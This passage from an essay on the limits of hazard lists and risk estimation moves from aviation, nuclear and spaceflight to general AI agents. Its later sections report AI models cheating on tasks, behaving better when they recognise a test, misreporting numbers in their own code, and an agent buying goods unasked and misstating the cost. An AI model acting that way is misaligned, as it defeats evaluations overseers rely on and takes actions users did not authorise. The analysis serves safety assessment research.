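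The comparison has limits. It covers only one project, and the auditors had to judge whether differently worded hazards were the same. The companies had also designed different equipment, so some hazards may have applied to only one of them. More importantly, the comparison cannot reveal hazards that both teams missed, so an overlap of 76 percent does not mean that the teams found 76 percent of the hazards.

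The companies gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. They differed by one grade on seven, by two grades on three and by three grades on two, which one company considered negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of these differences arose because one company's design used more toxic materials. But Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that even members of the same team varied considerably in how they scored the same failures, and that the method of combining their scores could change the order of priority.

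A European project tested chemical risk analysis by having several teams study the same ammonia storage plant. As Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, no two teams used exactly the same method to find hazards. Every team found the accidents the researchers considered most severe, but each also listed some scenarios that others did not. Their probability estimates varied more. Six teams estimated how often a pressurized ammonia tank would rupture, and some of their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The teams could visit the plant only once and had to send questions through a coordinator, which probably made their results differ more than usual.

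The most favourable figure comes from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, which had pairs of expert teams carry out separate HAZOPs of the same unit at several sites. It puts the overlap at 80 percent when the teams have accurate drawings and procedures and the right experts. That is close to the final result for the defence equipment. Even under good conditions, separate teams seem to produce lists that are fairly similar but not identical.

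### Lists compared with real incidents

Researchers can also compare the lists with what went wrong to find hazards that every team missed. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, did this for the two hospital teams. They searched three years of incident reports and found 22 that fell within the scope of the teams' analysis. Thirteen were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, and seven involved doses that patients never received.

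Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most commonly reported failure in the database. The researchers also found little relationship between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it. However, the sample is small and staff do not report every incident, so the true proportion of missed failures could be quite different.

Finnish researchers Suokas and Pyy had earlier tried a similar comparison with industrial methods in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988). They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a database, then judged which of the contributing factors each method would have identified if analysts had applied it to the whole plant. The four methods included FMEA and HAZOP, but not System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method in which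 analysts start from unacceptable losses and identify control actions that could lead to them.

Overall, the methods would have identified 55 percent of the contributing factors. The figure was 66 percent for physical equipment, 49 percent for human actions, and 33 percent for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken diagnoses of the plant's state were the hardest to find. These figures are judgments about what analysts would have found, and real teams might have done better or worse.

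Suokas had also run experiments with analysts who worked separately. In Caseley and colleagues' summary of the HAZOP results, the analysis found 71 percent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports, and the analysts' agreement on hazards reached 100 percent in only one of three experiments. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the search itself, which works more like a set of rules of thumb than an algorithm, so analysts can follow it correctly and still miss hazards.

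Most of the factors that Suokas and Pyy counted were causes, such as a maintenance error, and causes are harder to list completely than outcomes. Every team at the ammonia plant found the worst accidents, and Boeing had listed both a battery fire and uncommanded MCAS activation. The hospital teams did worse, but they were listing individual steps that could go wrong. For bounded systems, this handful of studies suggests that engineers usually list the worst outcomes but often miss some of their causes. Fukushima shows that analysts can leave out a major hazard too.

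### Why airliners are safe with incomplete lists

Even so, airliners have an excellent safety record. In October 2019, months after the second 737 MAX crash, the chair of the JATR put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. U.S. airlines had recorded one passenger death in more than ten years.

One reason is that engineers rarely start a list from nothing. A new airliner has most of the same functions as earlier ones, and many of its parts resemble parts that have flown for decades. The 737 MAX, for example, was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Engineers now list failures that surprised the engineers of earlier aircraft.

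Service experience also tends to reveal the most frequent omitted conditions first. An omitted catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour could cause about a hundred accidents in a fleet that flies 100 million hours. The first would come, on average, after a million hours, 1 percent of the way through the fleet's life. If investigators find the cause and the manufacturer fixes every aircraft, the other 99 or so never happen. An omitted condition at 10⁻⁹ would probably never cause an accident in that fleet, but it would also add very little risk.

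This process depends on people drawing the right lesson from the first accident. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered additions to the flight manual describing the effects of a false sensor reading and telling pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It left MCAS in place while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened about four months later.

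The authorities grounded the aircraft only after that. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues the agency addressed before the aircraft returned to service. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing also had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fitted together. The board that reviewed the redesign accepted a new integrated safety assessment in 2020.

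Experience is least useful for new features, and both aviation cases involved a new feature. Boeing and the FAA expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. According to the JATR, MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the regulations had never accounted for. With no service record for either feature, Boeing relied on one nail test for the battery and on assumptions about pilots for MCAS.

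Similarity to an older aircraft can also hide a problem. When a manufacturer modifies an existing design, the rules require it to reassess the parts that change and the areas they affect, but not the whole aircraft. The JATR found that this works for separate changes but does not adequately cover their combined effects, or how they interact with other systems and the crew. Decades of experience with the 737 could not show how pilots would cope with MCAS and many alarms at once, because no earlier 737 had MCAS.

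## Estimating the risk that a list leaves out

Engineers who cannot complete a list of failure conditions can still try to estimate how much risk it leaves out. Several fields have methods for estimating this risk numerically without identifying the missing conditions. If one of these methods worked for a general AI system, its makers might not need a complete list.

### Multiplying the known risk

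The simplest method is to multiply the calculated risk by a factor based on how much past calculations underestimated risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, derives such factors for NASA from the records of spacecraft, reactors, aircraft equipment and military systems. The factors cover more than omitted risk, because "unknown and underappreciated" risks include both accidents that nobody had thought of and accidents that analysts had listed but judged far less likely than they were, as Boeing did with the 787 batteries.

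The Space Shuttle provides the most detailed data. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, analysts built a full risk model of the Shuttle and used it to work out, in hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on each flight. For the first flight, in 1981, it was 1 in 12. In 1982, one consultancy had used engineering judgment to put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another used more data and estimated about 1 in 35, which was much closer.

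Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how much of the risk analysts could have calculated at the time. They removed from the model what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and compared the results. Just before Challenger's last flight in 1986, the 25th of the program, the risk calculated with hindsight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the assessed figure.

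Both accidents came from dangers that engineers already knew about but underestimated: the seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. The factor of five is therefore better evidence that the estimated probabilities were wrong than that the list left out failures. Benjamin and colleagues think the Shuttle had few unknown risks left by its first flight, because it drew on earlier rockets and engineers had tested its new parts extensively. A more novel system might have more unknown risks.

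The Shuttle's risk did not fall steadily either. NASA's redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 percent. But when NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris struck the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80 percent.

Uncrewed rockets have improved in a similar way. Across several countries' launch systems, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family, developed in great haste, started with about ten times its known risk, and the American Atlas with about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no extra risk, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its ten first-year launches. Engineers fixed each cause of failure as it appeared, and the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights.

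The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, about four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate. This comparison is rough, because the prediction was for American reactors and only Three Mile Island was in the United States. Benjamin and colleagues also count Fukushima as a known risk, although analysts had generally discounted floods from outside the plant.

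The data on other equipment is rougher still. Early failure rates were up to 12 times those of the mature product for some aircraft and power equipment, and up to six times for army helicopters, missiles and radar. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two to better technology, a figure they took from the Shuttle, which leaves factors of about six and three, respectively.

From all this they recommend a margin ratio, which is the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the known risk:

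total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

| Margin ratio | Multiply known risk by | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights or other cycles of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off | Several launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
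| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety; or significant time pressure and new technology, but with safety first and inclusive management | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | 10 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond existing knowledge, cost or schedule far ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights |

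The multiplier of two is more cautious than Delta's record suggests. A ratio of four is typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. If NASA accepted a 1 in 300 chance of losing a crew, a ratio of four would limit the calculated risk to 1 in 1,500, leaving the other four-fifths of the allowance for risks outside the calculation.

Benjamin and colleagues restrict the factors to systems whose known risk comes from a full assessment and agrees with the record of similar systems. The factors do not apply if analysts have knowingly left out an important source of risk. Most of the data comes from rockets, which fail far more often than airliners, so it provides little evidence on whether the same factors hold for risks near one in a billion.

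The weakest assumption is that omitted risk rises and falls with known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend it by arguing that safety improvements often protect against several dangers at once. After Columbia, for example, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a fix aimed at a single danger has no such benefit. In the earlier example of an aircraft with one large omitted condition, making every listed condition ten times less likely lowered the total risk by only about 8 percent. Estimating the total with a fixed multiplier would have given a fall of 90 percent.

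### The completeness factor

In Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the same idea appears as a fraction. The completeness factor C is the share of the total risk that the analysis has found:

C = known risk ÷ total risk

If C is 0.2 and the calculated risk is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. This is the same as a margin ratio of four.

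Nobody knows C exactly, so Everett and Dezfuli treat it as a range of values, some more likely than others. They combine it with the calculation through Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence. An analyst first states how likely the system is to fail from any cause, judging by similar systems. The analyst then asks how likely the calculated result would be for each possible value of the total risk, given how incomplete such calculations tend to be. Multiplying the two gives the updated belief:

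updated belief in a total risk ∝ prior belief × chance of the calculated result if that total were true

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the calculation gives an average failure probability of 0.1, the prior belief averages 0.3, and C averages 0.3. The updated belief averages 0.32. A manager with a limit of 0.2 would approve the system on the calculation alone but reject it after the update. However, the updated belief is close to the prior belief, so it mostly reflects what the analyst already thought. C adds no new evidence either, because Everett and Dezfuli chose its value to match NASA guidelines for systems such as the Shuttle.

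An advantage of the method over a fixed multiplier is that analysts can use successes to update the estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unknown causes would destroy a rocket on 1 flight in 10 or on 1 flight in 1,000. After 50 flights without a loss, the chance that the 1-in-10 figure is right falls from 50 percent to about half a percent. The same 50 flights would barely change the calculated risk from known causes.

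For rockets, the prior belief can come from launch history. The best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli consider it unlikely that a new design will fail less often than once in 500. They do not see the need for a prior as a serious restriction, since most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones. They add that without such a belief, an analyst would have no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. That claim is too strong, because surprises from earlier new technologies can give an analyst good reason to expect them from the next one, even with no idea how often they will occur.

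*Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) is more cautious about prior beliefs. When data is scarce, the choice of prior affects the answer, and analysts often cannot justify one precise choice. One remedy is to try every reasonable prior and see whether the decision changes. For example, if C, the fraction of the total risk that the list captures, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true risk anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100. That range is enough to show that the system meets a limit of 1 in 50, but not whether it meets a limit of 1 in 200.

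### How nuclear regulators deal with missing risks

American nuclear regulators mostly avoid putting a number on unknown risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) describes how reactor owners and the commission's staff should handle completeness uncertainty. This is the uncertainty in a risk estimate that comes from scenarios missing from the analysis. Analysts may not know about a missing scenario, or they may have knowingly left it out, perhaps because no good method exists for analyzing it or because it looked negligible.

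If analysts know about a risk that their list leaves out, they can often show that it does not matter. For a plant in the middle of a desert, they can ignore avalanches. For less obvious cases, they can calculate an upper limit from the worst credible outcome. If they have not modelled fires in a certain room, for example, they could assume that every fire there destroys all the equipment in the room and that no sprinkler works. If a fire starts there once in 1,000 years, and the rest of the plant would fail to prevent core damage in 1 out of 10,000 such fires, then fires in the room cause core damage at most once in 10 million years. If the upper limit is too high to ignore, the owner can analyse the scenario in more detail, extend the risk model, or change the proposal so that it no longer affects that part of the plant.

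None of this works for a scenario that nobody has thought of, as Drouin and colleagues acknowledge. They leave unknown scenarios to other methods, such as safety margins, and give no multiplier for them. The commission's staff do consider how close the calculated risk is to the limit. They need less justification when it is about a tenth of the limit or less, and when it is near the limit they are likely to audit the analysis and expect the owner to take extra precautions. The guidance does not present this gap as an allowance for unknown risks, but a calculated risk at a tenth of the limit would stay within it even after applying the largest of NASA's multipliers.

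Regulators can therefore approve a change to a reactor even though nobody has estimated the risk from unknown scenarios. They accept this partly because reactors have several layers of protection and because owners monitor performance and correct problems. An AI developer who cannot estimate the omitted risk resembles a reactor owner in that respect, but the reactor owner starts with a detailed model of known scenarios and a limit to compare it with.

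### Estimating what remains from what people have found

Statisticians have another approach, which needs no earlier systems for comparison. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating the chance of meeting something that had not yet appeared in a sample, and Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is simple:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events

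Suppose a hospital sorts 2,000 reports of medication errors by kind, and 60 kinds have only one report each. The chance that the next report is of a new kind is then about 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3 percent. This works because if one report is removed at random, the chance that none of the remaining reports is of the same kind is 60 in 2,000. The next report to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed.

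The estimate requires that future events come from the same source as the earlier ones. It also depends on how finely people sort events into kinds. If the hospital counts every difference of drug, dose and ward as a new kind, nearly every report is unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent. If it uses only a few broad kinds, the estimate falls almost to zero. The 3 percent is a share of reports and doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind of error could be harmless or fatal.

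Software testers can control these conditions better. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is one event, and its kind might be the route it takes through the program's code. If 50 routes have occurred only once in 10 million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new route is about 50 in 10 million, or 5 in a million. If the program has not crashed, and a crash would count as a new kind, the chance of a crash on the next input cannot be higher than that. This gives testers an upper estimate for a failure they have never seen, but only for inputs generated in the same way, not for those an attacker would choose after studying the program.

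Biologists use a related method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two hazard lists can take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = length of first list × length of second list ÷ entries on both

The two hospital teams in the English antibiotics experiment each listed 50 possible failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. The second team found 34 percent of the failures the first team listed, so if it also found 34 percent of all failures, there were about 147. The teams found 83 between them, which leaves about 64 that neither listed. The same calculation on the two defence companies' final lists gives a total of about 47 hazards. The companies had found 46, so only one would be missing.

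That last result is hard to believe. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training and checklists tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing hazards too low. The companies' lists from halfway through the work give an estimated total of about 68, so the estimate fell by nearly a third by the end. Even a correct count would not give a probability, because it would treat the omitted doses that both hospital teams missed as a single entry, however often they happened.

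### Testing the whole system

Engineers can avoid listing causes by running the whole system and counting how often it fails. Youngblood and Dezfuli compare this to car accident statistics, which measure road deaths without a list of every way a driver can crash.

If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

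p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. If p were any higher, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in n trials. So 300 successful trials show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent.

Very low targets take too long to test. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

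Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and relying on the versions not to fail together. To multiply the failure probabilities, engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, and showing this for such rare failures would also take an impractical amount of testing.

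In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, and an assessor has no other strong evidence about it, it has only about a 50 percent chance of running for the same time again without failing. A year of testing without a failure therefore gives about even odds of a second year without one, which is far from showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

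Language models can accumulate trials much faster than aircraft. People send deployed models billions of queries a day, so 3 billion trials might take only a day or two. But at that volume, a failure rate of one in a billion per query would mean several failures a day. For a failure that must never happen, developers also cannot wait to measure the rate in real use. They need to forecast it from a much smaller test before release.

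### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A few researchers have developed such forecasts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem as finding the probability of a bad output, given a description of the inputs the model will receive and a formal test that labels each output as bad or not bad. Sampling works when bad outputs are common enough to appear in the sample. When the expected number of bad outputs in the sample is far below one, the sample will almost always contain none, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

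Wu and Hilton studied a very simple kind of bad output, a single chosen token (a word or part of a word). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ for such tokens. Its method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common steps, and a computer can estimate each one from a modest sample. For example, if each of nine steps happens one time in ten once the previous step has happened, the whole chain happens one time in a billion. The method does this by working with the numbers inside the model instead of searching for text that triggers the token.

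The experiments used tiny models with one, two or four layers. Methods that search through text often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. An earlier method that also works inside the model tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu point out that overestimating can be an advantage when an underestimate would be dangerous.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-size models and more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model may refuse a request nearly every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each query in a small test. They converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores. Among the riskiest queries, the scores tend to lie on a straight line:

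log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ, and a and b come from fitting the line. Extending a line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives a rough estimate of how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries would be.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests of the most dangerous query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. This accuracy is useful for a test a hundred times smaller than the use it predicts. However, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and they could depend on which queries were in the test.

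All of this work estimates the probability of a failure that someone has already defined. Jones and colleagues had to name each substance and decide what counted as useful instructions, which they often judged by a specific sentence or keyword. The forecasts therefore cannot identify failures missing from the list. A developer could cover unlisted causes by defining the bad output much more broadly, for example as "any seriously harmful answer", but the judge's ability to recognise harm would then limit the forecast's accuracy.

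### Whether a general AI system meets the conditions

These methods need some combination of comparable predecessors, stable use, failures that people can recognise, and a system that behaves the same way in tests as in use. A narrow AI tool can come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a program that reads one type of medical scan does the same job every day, and doctors often learn later whether it was right. Each condition is harder for a general AI system to meet.

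General AI systems do have predecessors, since developers release new models often. But NASA's multipliers need a full calculation of the known risk, and no general AI system has one. An earlier model's record may also be a poor guide to the next model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Fable on a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs, and in 53 percent when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent to 7 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but anyone who had relied on Fable 5.1's record would have misjudged how Fable 5.2 responded to the added line.

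Stable use is hard to assume because people keep finding new tasks for a general system. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. A trial release to a limited group can help meet this assumption, but it cannot show how use will change later. Jones and colleagues also consider only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, though real attackers do. Parulekar and Liu note that deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards can make a rare failure much more common, so a probability of one in a billion under ordinary use does not show that the risk is low when someone is searching for the input that causes the failure.

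An airliner crash is obvious, but an AI system's failure can look like success. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks, it seemed to cheat hardly at all, and the few runs that the automatic grader flagged looked like the grader's mistakes. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. If people miss failures like this, every method that counts failures will give too low a figure. The problem may get worse as AI agents take on longer tasks. Pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

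The 3 ÷ n bound depends most on the last condition, that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. An aircraft part cannot detect that it is being tested, but AI models often remark that a situation looks like a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a million trials without a failure show only how it behaves when it recognises one.

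Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. Developers therefore cannot use a fixed multiplier to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because they do not know in advance whether a test will make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

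Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes how OpenAI has an unreleased model respond to a sample of real conversations that people had with earlier models. Because these conversations look natural, the model is less likely to identify them as a test. They also match actual use better than invented queries do. But they come from users of older models, and a more capable model may attract tasks that none of those users tried.

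## Why a general AI system resists a functional hazard assessment

The methods for estimating the risk from omitted failures are poorly suited to a general AI system, so it matters whether engineers could list its failure conditions. The most direct test is to apply the aviation procedure to an AI agent that carries out instructions on a computer.

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an early agent of this kind that used a web browser with a keyboard and mouse, much as a person does. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a later agent combines Operator's browser with a research tool that writes long reports, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside data such as files on Google Drive.

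### An attempted assessment

The engineers would start by listing the agent's functions. They cannot get these from a description of its tools, because it does not cover what people will use the tools for. An engineer who knows that the agent can operate a web browser still does not know who might get hurt when the browsing goes wrong. The only function that covers every use is "carry out the user's instruction". The engineers would then ask what happens if the agent fails to do this, does it wrongly, or does something nobody asked for.

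| Failure condition | A mild case | A severe case | Severity class | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not carry out the instruction | A restaurant table stays unbooked | A hospital's urgent order for blood never reaches the supplier | Anything from no safety effect to catastrophic | Unknown |
| Agent carries out the instruction wrongly | Old emails lose their labels | Patients on a ward get the wrong doses | Anything from no safety effect to catastrophic | Unknown |
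| Agent does something nobody asked for | It buys a dozen eggs | It changes the chemical dosing at a water-treatment plant | Anything from no safety effect to catastrophic | Unknown |

A columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $13.19, according to the NZ Herald. Fees and a tip brought the order to about $31, although Operator reported a total of $19.68. OpenAI had meant Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant action.

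The first difficulty is that every row of the assessment lists the same function. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for household robots. Traditional hazard analysis takes a finite list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and works out the risks of each. A robot that accepts any request has what the paper calls an "effectively infinite functional space". *ARGOS* instead derives hazards from the attributes of whatever the request involves, such as a child's sudden movements. It expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios by combining up to three risk factors at a time.

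This produces far more hazards than a fixed list of functions would, but it does not make the list complete. The attributes come from rules that experts wrote, so the method still depends on what they thought of. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with 100 risk factors making 166,750 sets of one, two or three. Chen and colleagues judged the quality and variety of the scenarios, which does not show what share of all hazards they found.

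The second row needs a standard for what counts as wrong. The instruction "book a table for two at seven" has a clear standard, so aviation's prompts work well and identify failures such as no table, the wrong time or two tables. The standard is much less clear for "summarize the evidence against this suspect". According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, people can calculate the accuracy of narrow AI against a task fixed in advance, but general-purpose AI has no settled standard of correctness for its open-ended outputs.

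In a document on a later version of Operator, OpenAI describes mistakes as actions "misaligned with the user's intent". To identify mistakes under that description, an engineer would have to know what each user meant. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because their names match the word "old". The third row also depends on what the user meant, because most instructions don't spell out the steps. If a user asks an agent to find eggs, buying them clearly goes beyond the request, but opening an account with a shop to see its prices might not.

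The severity column fails next, because severity depends on context and an agent may work anywhere with a computer. One loss in the braking table also had several severity classes, but engineers could separate them with four phases of operation and a warning light. Car engineers similarly rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the driver can prevent the harm). *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine language models on this kind of analysis. The models described plausible hazards but rated the risks poorly, largely because they left out the driving situation or misjudged controllability. Context is therefore a common source of error even for cars, whose main driving situations engineers can at least list.

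The same mistake by a general AI system can be more or less severe depending on the task. Sherwood News reported that in OpenAI's own tests of Operator on 100 sample tasks, it made a consequential mistake 13 percent of the time. These mistakes included removing labels from emails in bulk and setting the wrong date for a reminder to take medicine. A wrong date on a reminder to watch a film is a nuisance, but on a medicine reminder it could kill someone who depends on the medicine.

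### No equivalent of the flight hour

The last column needs a unit of exposure. A flight hour works well because one hour in an airliner is much like another, with the same functions in use and a similar number of people on board. For an agent, possible units include a task, a single action and an hour of running time.

A task can be one email or a day's work. If a regulator allowed one catastrophe per billion tasks, counting a 1,000-step job as 1,000 tasks instead of one would allow a developer a thousand times as many catastrophes for the same work. Hours are no better, because an agent might spend an hour waiting for a web page or, in another of Syed and colleagues' examples, get stuck in a loop and send 10,000 unwanted requests.

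Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, came closest to filling in this column. They tested agents on 26 airline customer-service tasks and checked them against four rules, such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the right amount. Each violation counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

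An agent that broke a rule in 10 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, would get a safety score of 0.95, which is 1 minus the product of the two numbers. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the method of multiplying frequency by severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to it. The overall reliability score excludes safety so that averaging does not hide rare disasters.

The calculation is possible because the benchmark's tasks, tools and rules are fixed. This suggests that the missing unit is the least serious of the gaps. Once somebody decides what an agent is for, a unit is easy to find, such as a payment, a prescription or a customer call. A general agent lacks a single unit that means roughly the same thing across all its uses.

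### Whether a shorter list would do

A defender of the procedure could reply that engineers need only a coarse list. The FAA reduced the failures of a complex windshear computer to three, and an agent's failures might likewise reduce to wrong action, no action and harmful help. It is hard to think of a failure that falls outside all three.

Short lists of this kind already exist. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists three areas of risk: harmful tasks, model mistakes, and prompt injections (text on a web page or in an email that an agent mistakes for instructions). *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for classifying unsafe behaviour by agents, lists 14 failure modes and 10 types of harm.

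Assigning a severity class at that level is difficult. *AgentDoG 1.5* treats failure modes and harms as separate dimensions, so an analyst can pair a mode such as "incorrect tool parameters" with any of the ten harms. There are 140 possible pairs in total, and even a single pair is too broad for one severity class, because incorrect parameters that cause physical harm could result in a bruise or several deaths.

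An engineer could grade each entry by its worst case, much as the FAA suggests conservative assumptions for complex electronics. Every wrong action by a general agent would then count as catastrophic, and the developer would have to prevent lost email labels as rigorously as deaths, with a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Operator made mistakes in 13 of 100 tasks, and the newsletter thezvi reports that asking users to confirm actions cut the error rate by 90 percent. If a task counted as a flight hour, the remaining 1.3 percent would still be 13 million times the limit.

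Syed and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they graded 12 examples of agent failures. They rated every example as critical or high severity because they assumed a typical high-stakes setting wherever the consequences depended on context. They acknowledge that actual severity varies.

The short list would be better if it graded failures by use. Syed and colleagues also sort deployments into four tiers: critical for healthcare, high for managing financial accounts, moderate for scheduling and low for looking up information. Combining the three failures with the four tiers gives 12 rows, and an engineer could give most of them a defensible severity class.

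That could work for an agent that stays in one tier, but a general agent does not. A reminder to take medicine, for example, involves both scheduling and healthcare. A person or system would have to sort each request into a tier before the agent acted on it, and choosing the wrong tier would itself be a failure condition that needs a severity class.

### No operating envelope

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) traced the problem to the lack of an operating envelope, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A self-driving system, for example, might be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets or in a storm. General models have no such limits, and Khlaaf argued that the number of possible applications makes their risk "intractable" to evaluate.

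Khlaaf compared this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. The paper recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It also includes a four-grade severity scale for general models, with death in the top grade and discrimination that may lead to harm in the second. Engineers can therefore write a severity scale for AI, but they can't apply it until they know how the system will be used.

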